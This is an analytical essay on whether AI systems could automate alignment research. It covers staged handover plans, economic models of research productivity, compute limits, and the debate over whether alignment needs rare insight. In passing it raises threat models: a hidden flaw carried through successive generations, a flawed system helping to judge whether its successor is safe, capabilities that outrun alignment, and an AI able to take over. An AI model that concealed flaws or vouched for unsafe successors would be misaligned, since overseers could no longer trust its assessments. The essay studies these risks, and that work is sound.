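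The critic doubted this because the methods on the list are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a one in five chance that all the methods rest on the same false assumption and do nothing. If they do nothing, the risk stays at 50%, so the overall risk is at least 10%, no matter how many more methods the AI systems develop.

He also asked: if alignment mostly needs ordinary machine-learning research, why not ask a large funder for a billion dollars now and pay every available machine-learning researcher to do it? If researcher hours were the only shortage, money should be able to relieve it without waiting for AI.

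The proponent gave two reasons for waiting. First, much of the work becomes easier once there are powerful AI systems to experiment on. Second, the work is hard to check and scale up, so paying the wider machine-learning community would not simply produce more of it. He expected AI systems to be easier to direct than that community. His first reason is good because nobody can run experiments on a model that does not yet exist. The second supports the critic's case. If people cannot easily tell whether other people have done this research well, they will have the same trouble with AI systems, and they will spend much more than six minutes on each delegated hour. Both the proponent and the critic treated the numbers as guesses.

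### Handing over from each generation to the next

Even a tenfold speed-up in human-level research might not be enough to align a system far more capable than humans. The case for more researcher hours therefore depends on a step-by-step handover, in which people align a system about as capable as themselves, that system helps align a somewhat more capable one, and so on. Leike said in 2023 that he did not know how to align a superintelligence, and that the problem might be too hard for anyone alive. He thought people only had to solve the substantially easier problem of aligning the next generation of models.

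OpenAI made automating alignment research its official plan in 2023. Within four years, its Superalignment team was to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, as Jan Leike explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety plans also rely on AI systems to help align stronger ones, as do separate plans by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

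The handover works like a proof by induction, in which a first case and a rule for getting from each case to the next cover every case, except that here each step is uncertain. If every handover had an independent 95% chance of introducing no hidden flaw, ten in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time. Flaws that people or AI systems notice are less serious, because the step can be redone. This calculation understates the harm of a hidden flaw, because the flawed system then helps decide whether its successor is safe.

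A deeper objection is that some problems may appear only in systems much more capable than people, and human-level researchers may be unable to solve them in advance. Some pessimists think developers cannot learn to align dangerous systems by adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping the good behaviour carries over. They would rather stop and find ways to make people more intelligent first. Christiano concedes part of this when he asks why anyone should think AIs will solve alignment if humans don't.

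His main reply is that developers can keep training and checking their systems as ability gradually increases, so each generation faces only a small change instead of one big jump from weak systems to strong ones. This is a strong reply to the claim that good behaviour must suddenly break down. It is weaker against problems that build up gradually, since the same small change repeated at every step can still produce something that human-level researchers do not understand.

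The steps also have to be small in practice, and someone has to stop at each one for long enough to do the research. Christiano himself expects no strong technical barrier around human level and not much time between weak and very strong systems. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thinks it would be particularly hard to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. An alignment MVP would have to be at that level. If AI research speeds up tenfold at that point, a gap that used to last a year would last about five weeks.

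Carlsmith accepts that the handover could fail even in principle, because top-human-level research may never be enough, however much of it is done and even with help from the more capable systems it leads to. People would then have to give up on superintelligence or look for ways to get better human researchers, such as simulating human brains in detail. Automated research could still help by producing evidence that such research isn't enough, which might persuade developers to stop.

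### Whether companies would spend the labour on alignment

AI companies already have thousands of human researchers and assign most of them to making AI more capable. A company with thousands of AI systems that match human researchers could put them all to work on alignment, but critics of the handover plans see no reason to expect that it would. The leading company will probably have a rival only a few months behind, so the commercial argument for making AI more capable will be just as strong as it is now.

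OpenAI's record supports this worry. Mint reports that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team at launch, but within a year it had dissolved the team and both of the team's leaders had left. The company could reply that alignment research continued elsewhere in the organisation, and that dissolving one team is weak evidence about what it would do with a nearly dangerous system. Even so, this is the clearest case so far of a developer announcing a handover plan, committing resources to it, and then changing course.

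Companies might not need to shift their priorities very much, however. Suppose a company gives 5% of its research labour to alignment and keeps doing so as AI makes all its researchers a hundred times more productive. The amount of alignment research then grows a hundredfold too. Alignment could even advance faster than capabilities if shortages of computing power slow capabilities research more than alignment research. But a constant share keeps alignment from falling behind only if the problem does not become harder faster than the labour grows, and nobody has measured how quickly the problem becomes harder. Carlsmith wants developers to slow down as well as automate, because he thinks rushing through a large amount of automated alignment research while AI capabilities were taking off would be extremely dangerous.

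## How much progress extra hours buy

A company that puts a hundred times as much labour into alignment research should not expect a hundred times the progress. Economists have studied how research output depends on research labour in other fields, and their usual starting point is a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In one common notation it reads:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

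Here $A$ is the stock of useful knowledge or technology, and $dA/dt$ is the rate at which it grows. $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\theta$ is a constant for how productive research is in general.

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how the rate of progress changes when more people work at the same time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls $\lambda$ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, doubling the labour less than doubles the rate, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. With 100 times the labour, progress is $100^{0.5} = 10$ times as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and about 32 times as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.75. Making progress 100 times as fast would take 10,000 times the labour if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and about 460 times if $\lambda$ is 0.75.

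The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Old discoveries can make new ones easier, but researchers also use up the easy ones. Tadepalli's examples of easy discoveries already used up in AI research are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Both were large gains that nobody can make again. With constant labour, each doubling of knowledge takes $2^{1-\phi}$ times as long as the one before, which is twice as long if $\phi$ is 0 and the same time if $\phi$ is 1.

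If the amount of labour, $L$, stays constant over time, the time needed to get from one level of knowledge to another is proportional to $1/L^{\lambda}$, whatever $\phi$ is. If today's alignment field would need 50 years to reach a solution, a field with 100 times the labour would need 5 years if $\lambda$ is 0.5, or about 19 months if it is 0.75. $\phi$ affects how long today's field would need.

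The model can't show whether alignment research lacks hours or insight, because it assumes that hours are enough. Since $L$ is a single quantity, enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Faster copies and more copies

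The penalty in $\lambda$ applies to people working in parallel. If developers run the same team 100 times faster instead of adding 99 more teams, nobody has new colleagues whose work they might duplicate, so the team makes 100 times as much progress per calendar year. A lab that runs $n$ times as many copies at $s$ times the speed makes $s\,n^{\lambda}$ times as much progress. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, ten times the copies at ten times the speed gives about 32 times the progress, while 100 times the copies at the original speed gives 10 times.

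That assumes the rest of the world keeps up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when a share $w$ of the work stays at its old pace and the rest goes $s$ times faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

If a fifth of the time goes to waiting for experiments or human decisions, doing everything else 100 times faster gives an overall speed-up of $1/(0.2 + 0.008)$, or about 4.8. Infinitely fast thinking would give 5. In the earlier argument about a five- to tenfold speed-up, human attention limited the gain from delegated work in the same way.

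| What the lab adds | Progress if nothing has to wait | Progress if a fifth of the work has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the copies, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times the copies, $\lambda$ = 0.75 | 32 times | 4.4 times |
| The same team at 100 times the speed | 100 times | 4.8 times |

The choice between buying copies and buying speed matters a great deal when none of the work has to wait, but hardly matters once a fifth of it does. At that point, the lab would do better to reduce the waiting. Cutting the share of work that has to wait from a fifth to a twentieth would raise the fast team's speed-up from 4.8 to about 17.

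Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* illustrates the waiting with a robot factory. Engineers have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, and it will probably take several rounds of this before the factory is more productive. Adding engineers does not remove the time these rounds take, but an accurate enough simulator of the production line could, because the engineers could then test many changes at once. The article therefore treats "parallelization technology" as a separate input to research. On this view, a field can absorb only so much effort with its present tools. That is more pessimistic than the standard model, in which extra labour always helps at least a little. In alignment, a good test-bed for deception might save time in the same way as the simulator, as long as the results carry over to real systems.

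### Research that has to happen in order

Some research may take a long time however many people work on it. One alignment researcher illustrated this in 2022 with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years and can't be shortened by adding people. Solving alignment would therefore take 25 years with 184 people or with a million. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to solve alignment, even if it also gets all 900 parallel person-years done.

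The researcher was arguing against people who speed up AI development in order to have better systems to study, and gave the numbers only as an illustration. Applied to automation, the toy model is a much stronger argument against relying on more copies than against relying on faster ones. A million simulated researchers at normal speed would still need 25 years. Four of them at 100 times normal speed would need three months, if their work never had to wait for anything and the predictor could sustain such long chains of reasoning.

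Research is likely to need long serial stretches because fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, which someone then has to spend years rebuilding, as Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck did for algebraic geometry. Sometimes this takes a new generation who know the existing techniques but are young enough to see the problem differently. The researcher thinks that people can observe the behaviour of AI systems in parallel, but that developing a theory of minds and goals takes serial time.

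One reader objected that all the historical examples come from mathematics or theory, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineering sped up greatly when governments spent more on it in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that engineers can help in large numbers once someone works out how to approach it.

A third reader pointed out that parallel attempts are worth more if the value of research results has a heavy tail, meaning that a few results are worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose the chance that a result is worth more than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$. The expected value of the best of $N$ attempts then grows roughly as $N^{1/a}$. With $a = 2$, 100 times as many attempts make the best result about ten times as valuable, and with $a$ only just above 1, they make it nearly 100 times as valuable. These gains are far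 larger than under a bell curve, though each attempt still takes its minimum time.

In a reply to Leike's *Alignment MVP*, another researcher argued for doing alignment research before AI can take over most of it, because some of the work has long serial dependencies. It may also be hard to scale the field up quickly, and early work can make larger investments useful later. The same researcher was optimistic about alignment largely because weak AI systems should be able to help with it, so the argument was about when to do the research. If the serial part takes 25 years, each year of it that people finish now leaves AI systems one year less to do.

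### What happened as other fields grew

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with progress across a range of industries, products and firms, and finds that effort is rising substantially while progress per researcher is falling sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (The Register, 2017), an article about an earlier version of the paper, gives the decline in semiconductor research productivity as about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves productivity about every ten years.

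These figures do not show whether the extra researchers duplicated one another's work or whether the remaining ideas were harder to find. If progress doubled 25 times at a constant pace while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, the standard model gives $1-\phi = \lambda\log_2 18/25$. The record therefore fits both a $\lambda$ of 1 with a $\phi$ of about 0.83 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 with a $\phi$ of about 0.92.

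How bad the record looks also depends on what counts as progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first. It is not very surprising that this takes more people. If alignment requires a certain number of further insights rather than doublings, a falling growth rate in another industry is weak evidence of how long those insights will take.

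As a field grows, its researchers may also become worse at noticing new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing the number of papers published in each subject each year with changes in the most-cited papers. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in successive years had a predicted correlation of 0.25. With 100,000 papers a year, the predicted correlation was 0.74, so the leading papers mostly kept their places.

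Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a new paper without citing the older work it built on. The predicted share of papers that disrupted more than they developed fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000. The share in the top 5% for disruption fell from 8.8% to 0.6%. A hundredfold increase in papers still meant about 27 times as many disruptive papers and about 7 times as many highly disruptive ones. If we treat papers as labour and disruptive papers as progress, those increases correspond to a $\lambda$ of about 0.7 and 0.4. I put little weight on either number, since a paper can be valuable without being disruptive, or disruptive without being valuable.

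They suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, so researchers avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also compete with each other, and when too many arrive at once, none gets enough attention to spread through the field. The median successful paper took nine years to enter the most-cited 0.1% in a small field but less than a year in the largest fields, which suggests that papers in the largest fields become famous quickly or not at all.

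The study is observational, and Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. The most obvious alternative is that fields become larger and more settled as they age. Chu and Evans found significant effects of size beyond the effects of time, which makes this explanation less likely. Citations are also only a rough guide to what a field has learned.

### Whether computing power runs out first

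Extra researchers help little if they lack the computing power to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much this limits AI research. They replaced $L$ in the standard model with a combination of labour and research computing power. The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can substitute for the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough extra labour can compensate for a fixed amount of computing power, for example by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, however much labour a company adds.

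Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they could estimate $\sigma$ from how far the companies shifted from people to computing. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour substitutes for computing power very well.

They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computing became cheaper. On this assumption, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

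The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so, as they acknowledge, the low estimate could be badly wrong. The high estimate is also insecure, because it fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

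*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a position between the two, for technology in general. It combines cognitive labour with physical labour and equipment, and gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of US spending on research and development. Increasing cognitive labour alone a hundredfold then increases research effort 25-fold. After the penalty for working in parallel, progress is about 5 times as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 11 times as fast if it is 0.75.

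Tadepalli deals with a different use of computing power, which is running the AI researchers themselves, and leaves out limits on experiments. In this model AI can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the people could do alone, where $\sigma$ now describes how well one kind of task can make up for another. If AI can do 80% of the tasks and they cannot replace the remaining 20% at all ($\sigma = 0$), the ceiling is 5, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the ceiling is 62, because a great deal more of the automated work partly makes up for a shortage of the rest. So it matters a lot whether the human part of alignment research is something that more experiments could partly replace. If it is the judgement that a definition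 of a goal is the right one, the lower ceiling seems more realistic.

Tadepalli then asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without any new chips or human researchers. For that to happen, the range of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power must both improve fast enough as research effort grows. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a ratio that has to exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, whose 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, which Tadepalli warns is not a probability. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. On these estimates, a company with a fixed number of chips is more likely to run short of AI researchers than of tasks they can do.

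To measure the range of tasks, Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every research task that would take a human expert less than a certain amount of time, and none that would take longer. This simplification is reasonable for coding but much less so for conceptual alignment research, where writing an idea down can take far less time than finding out whether it is right.

### What carries over to alignment

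Amdahl's law applies to alignment too, because it depends only on how much of the work has to wait. But the estimates of $\lambda$ and $\phi$ do not carry over. Nobody has measured either for alignment, and Whitfill and Wu left both to future work even for AI research in general. It is also unclear what to measure, since alignment has no equivalent of the number of components on a chip.

$\lambda$ might be higher in a young field than in an old one, because newcomers can work on neglected projects for some time before they duplicate each other's work. It would probably be lower for copies of a single model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. $\phi$ is just as uncertain. It could be higher if many easy discoveries are left, or lower if the field lacks the basic concepts that would let each discovery help with the next.

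The problem Chu and Evans describe might be milder for AIs doing research, because they could read every new paper. But the people who decide what to rely on could not, and automation could turn alignment from a small field into a very large one within months instead of decades.

If the important faults appear only in the most capable systems, computing power would tightly limit alignment research, because every experiment would need a near-frontier system.

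The speed of alignment research matters relative to the speed of the research that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith lists too little time among the ways that automating alignment could fail, even for developers who have an alignment MVP. Keeping alignment's share of the labour constant would not rule this out. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.75 for capabilities research, which has clear measures of success and is easy to split into parallel tasks, and 0.5 for alignment. A company that gives both a hundred times the labour then speeds up capabilities 32-fold and alignment tenfold. To keep pace, alignment would need a thousand times the labour.

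## The case that alignment lacks rare insight

Some researchers think even a thousand times as much labour would do little for alignment, because the field lacks ideas that most researchers would never have. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI are the best-known defenders of this view. They also think an AI system able to come up with those ideas would be dangerous.

### Soares on understanding minds

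Soares gave his version in the 2022 interviews, though he did not review McKenzie's summary. He thinks solving alignment requires an understanding of how to control minds, which people do not have. An AI system that did the hard parts for them would need that understanding. Getting it takes a higher grade of cognition than most engineering, so a system able to get it could also do many dangerous things. Soares compares this to teaching an AI to drive a blue car, which also makes it able to drive a red one. A complete, working solution is also a very small target, and steering a dangerous system towards a small target is the alignment problem itself, so handing the hard parts to an AI makes the task no easier.

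Soares accepts that language models can help with writing, brainstorming and running experiments, but he thinks these tasks account for little of the difficulty. In a post about current research proposals, he says most of them neglect a "hard bit" he calls the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities begin to carry over to a very wide range of tasks but its alignment does not carry over nearly as well. Many of the properties researchers had relied on then no longer hold.

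How worrying Soares's argument is depends on what understanding is missing. Knowledge of how to give a mind any goal would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and in that case the comparison with cars is a good one. But it is hard to see what harm would come from a satisfactory definition of what it means for a mouse to have a goal. Soares could reply that the general ability to come up with such a definition is dangerous, because it would be useful for other hard problems too. But a person might also have this ability, and one such person could not take over the world, though a million fast copies of that person might.

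### Yudkowsky on talent

Yudkowsky makes a more personal argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about why advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He thinks AI safety mostly attracts people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field could not recognise real progress if someone made it. He therefore expects another billion dollars to produce mostly noise. This may explain why funders do not pay every available machine-learning researcher to work on alignment.

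Yudkowsky also doesn't think funders could get great alignment work by paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each. He argues that such people usually made their names in fields with quick feedback on whether a result is good, and may do much worse without it. They probably would not know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad. He has somewhat more hope for very talented people, especially in their twenties, who are truly interested and have done the reading. He would also have a little more hope if funders separated promising large rewards for good work after it is done from paying people in advance who might produce it.

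He is looking for the ability to notice fatal difficulties without anyone else pointing them out. His test is whether a person could have written the list from scratch. He says that apparently nobody else wrote it, even though he had been busy with other things for years, and concludes that only one person can do this.

That is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Other people who noticed the same problems may have seen no reason to write them all down, and Yudkowsky himself allows that some may have been unable to explain them clearly. One reader also doubted that his claim to have worked everything out unprompted fits his own account of his early years.

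A passage near the end of the essay suggests that the ability is much more common. Yudkowsky describes a world likely to survive, in which half the people who would have gone into string theory work on alignment instead and make real progress. If he is right, many people alive today could do the work but are working on something else.

### A field without a paradigm

Yudkowsky also calls the problems "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean the theories, methods and examples that a field shares. A paradigm gives researchers problems to work on and a standard for judging the answers. Yudkowsky thinks most scientists are not trained to work without one, and so do not realise how much harder it is.

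John Wentworth, another of the interviewees, likewise thinks the alignment community is still quite confused about the problem, which makes it hard to know how far away a solution is. He also argues that people cannot successfully outsource a problem they do not understand. People even disagree about which research addresses the problem. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety, says that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, though it adds that what counts as such work is often debatable.

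Nintil, a blog about science and progress, contrasts biology with fundamental physics. In biology, the existing framework is still very fruitful. Researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of some bacteria, worked out what they were for, turned them into the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and then improved the tool, all without having to overthrow an accepted theory. In fundamental physics, according to Nintil, there has been no progress since the 1970s, so perhaps someone needs to discard a key assumption. The physicist Lee Smolin believes that only about two dozen theorists are seriously trying to do this for quantum gravity and quantum theory.

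The work on deceptive language models resembles biology in this respect, and the dispute about the mouse resembles fundamental physics. A system that predicts what typical researchers would do could help a great deal with research like CRISPR, but it would be less useful for finding the assumption that physicists should discard, because typical researchers share it.

### Rare among people, or beyond all of them

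"Alignment lacks insight" can mean that very few people could have the necessary ideas, or that nobody could. To see why this matters, suppose that a share $q$ of capable researchers could solve the problem if they worked on it. If $n$ such researchers do work on it, and whether one of them can solve it is independent of whether the others can, the probability that at least one can is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

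If one researcher in a thousand has the ability ($q = 0.001$), a field of 600 has a 45% chance of including at least one person who has it, and a field of 6,000 has a 99.8% chance. If $q$ is zero, the chance is zero for a field of any size.

So superhuman research quality is needed for this insight only if the insight is beyond every human. If a few people are capable of it, research at their level is enough. Running a million copies of one of them would help greatly if the predictor could imitate that person well, whereas copies of a typical researcher would not help because they would all lack the ability.

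Yudkowsky argues that the insight alignment needs is rare. He says that none of the difficulties he lists is impossible for "merely human science and engineering", given a hundred years and unlimited retries. If we had a textbook from a century in the future containing the simple ideas that work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

His example of such an idea comes from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks passed signals through a complicated function called a sigmoid, which works badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually replaced it with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

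$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$$

A child could understand this function, but researchers took decades to discover it, confirm that it worked and make it popular.

Yudkowsky does think superhuman ability is needed, but for a task other than alignment research. He thinks the first people to build an aligned AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. People cannot do this now, so the AI would have to work out things they could not, and they would be unable to fully check its plan. This doesn't imply that the research needed to align the AI must also be superhuman. People might align a system that goes on to do things they could not do themselves, which is the aim of most of the handover plans.

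The hundred years need not be an obstacle, because a predictor running at 100 times normal speed could do a century of work in a year. The unlimited retries are more of a problem, since even fast researchers cannot safely fail and try again with a system capable of killing everyone. They could use their century to think and experiment on weaker systems, but he expects many of the important problems to appear only in stronger ones.

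Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could build a powerful predictor of the right person, because people leave so much of their thinking out of their writing. A model powerful enough to contain intelligences that figure people out could make up for this, but he thinks it would then no longer really be imitating them.

Another limit is the small amount of text for models to learn from, as one researcher pointed out in 2022. Google's mathematical model Minerva had learned from about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of people solving problems clearly and correctly. All the alignment research written by then came to about 100 million tokens, and only a small part of it consisted of clear and correct solutions. If few people have the necessary ability, the useful sample is even smaller, because it includes only their writing.

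It is less clear whether Soares thinks alignment is beyond the best human researchers. In the interview summary, he compares alignment with most engineering tasks, not with the limits of the best people. He says an AI would have to understand minds in a way that people do not, which leaves open whether people ever could. He also names some research proposals he finds promising, which would be a little odd if he thought the problem was beyond everyone. His argument about danger works whether or not he thinks so, as long as a system able to solve alignment could also do enough other things to be dangerous.

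### Whether average scientists matter

Other sciences offer some evidence on how rare important contributors are. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre", in the translation given by The Spectator (1972). Sociologists of science call this view the Ortega hypothesis. The rival view, that great scientists build mainly on the work of other great scientists, is the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

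In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, Cole and Cole (1972) tested Ortega's claim in physics. They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked up whose work those papers cited. Nintil reports that 60% of the citations went to physicists at the top nine departments, who made up 21% of the profession. The 26% of physicists who had won at least one award received 70% of the citations, about 6.6 times as many per head as physicists without an award. Papers of minor importance also drew disproportionately on work by the elite.

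Cole and Cole tentatively concluded that physics could train fewer people without slowing down. One objection is that important papers may have needed the 15–20% of their cited work that came from outside the elite. Cole and Cole replied that many people could have done that work, but that someone like the particle physicist Murray Gell-Mann would be much harder to replace.

Nearly forty years later, *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of papers. It examined papers published in 2003 in 6,578 journals, including almost 250,000 papers in the life sciences. In all four broad fields studied, papers that became highly cited were more likely than others to cite work in the top 1% by citations. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical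 and social sciences.

These citations might reflect fame more than usefulness. To test this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how often others would cite them. The results hardly changed, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a new paper can have a famous author. They also point out that top papers still cite a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it. Citations also don't record help from technicians, which matters for Ortega's claim because he was writing about experimental science.

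The best evidence against cutting the number of scientists comes from Cole and Meyer (1985). American physics departments hired many more assistant professors in the 1960s and then many fewer in the 1970s. If only a fixed number of people had the talent for good physics, the larger groups should have contained a smaller share of successful researchers. The share hardly changed, so hiring more people produced roughly proportionally more good physicists, even though 45% of those hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations in the next 11 years. According to Nintil, Cole admitted that this contradicted what he had suggested in 1972.

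Both results can be right, because a minority of physicists can do most of the important work even if a larger field contains a larger minority. In the formula above, $q$ was small but did not fall as $n$ grew, at least over the range Cole and Meyer could observe. This is good news for recruiting more people to alignment, but it's less relevant to a predictor that makes copies of the people already in the field.

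The elite in these studies is also much larger than the one Yudkowsky has in mind. Nintil estimates it at 1–5% of working scientists, or 6 to 30 people in a field of 600. A predictor that reliably imitated the best 30 people in alignment would still be predicting human-level work. It would need a prompt that selects those people, but writing that prompt is much easier than finding a single unknown genius.

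### When a star scientist dies

Unexpected deaths provide something closer to an experiment on what happens without a particular scientist, which citation counts cannot show. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. On average they were 57 years old, had published 139 papers and had worked with 47 of the medical-school faculty in the data. The paper compared their surviving collaborators with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died.

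After a star's death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5–8% and did not recover. If this applied equally to all 47, it would be like losing two to four of them in addition to the star. The fall was larger for those whose work was closest to the star's. It was not larger for collaborators of stars who were well connected to the main funding agency, though one would expect it to be if the stars had mainly helped with money. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had lost "an irreplaceable source of ideas".

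A later study of whole subfields makes the stars look much more replaceable. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 stars who died while still active, not all of them suddenly, with similar subfields whose stars survived. Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. This second group was much larger and its output kept growing, so it made up for the whole loss within five years.

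Most of the additional papers came from outsiders who had not been very active in the subfield while the star was alive. These papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited, drew on newer science, and rarely built on the star's own work. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars do not seem to have kept them away by controlling money or journals.

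The two studies are consistent if a star's particular ideas are hard to replace but the subfield can make progress with different ones. Alignment could then survive the loss of any one researcher, as long as others were ready to enter the field. American medical schools have over 200,000 faculty members who might move into a subfield this way, while alignment has a few hundred researchers. If the presence of one star discourages outsiders with good ideas, filling the field with thousands of simulations of its leading researchers might discourage them more.

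Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently. They also describe biomedicine as a science with a settled framework. The newcomers they studied brought in new ideas without overturning existing ones, so the study provides little evidence about how replaceable the founders of a new framework are.

### Whether someone else would have had the idea

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If such cases are common, few people are indispensable. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time, including the steamboat, which had five claimants. According to Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas found these cases by searching scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks from 1420 to 1901.

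The sociologist Robert Merton had collected some 260 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of people are paying attention to the problem. Alignment may not meet either condition, and it does not meet the second if *PSA* is right that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence.

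INSEAD Knowledge notes that critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about when two ideas are the same. A more basic problem is that a list of simultaneous discoveries does not show how often they happen. So Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that counted all the ideas in a field, including those that only one person had.

In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone else had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists must usually submit each new protein structure to a shared database before publishing it, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same one. This happened for 2.9% of proteins.

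We can use such figures to estimate the chance that an idea stays undiscovered if the person who had it gives up. If the chance that someone else publishes it each year is $p$, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is $(1-p)^{20}$.

| Chance of discovery each year | Chance that nobody finds it in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 67% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

Clancy thinks 10% may be more realistic for ideas that are obviously important, because many more people pursue them. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. So someone would probably make the main discoveries anyway, even if the details were missed.

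The exception is an idea that turns out to be important but did not look promising beforehand. When mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the West worked largely apart, the American Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, and then found that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on such problems. The ReLU seems to be a similar case. If the missing ideas in alignment are like this, they could be rare in practice even though thousands of people are clever enough to have them.

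More researchers would help find rare insights, provided they think independently. If a field has a 2% chance of finding an idea in a given year, a field with 100 times as many independent researchers would have an 87% chance. Copies of one model would be much less independent.

### What the history of science cannot show

All this evidence makes it less likely that alignment depends on one or two irreplaceable people, but it has almost no bearing on whether the problem is too hard for any human. Until very recently, only people had solved scientific problems, so a list of solved problems would contain only those within human ability, whether people could eventually solve every problem or only half of them.

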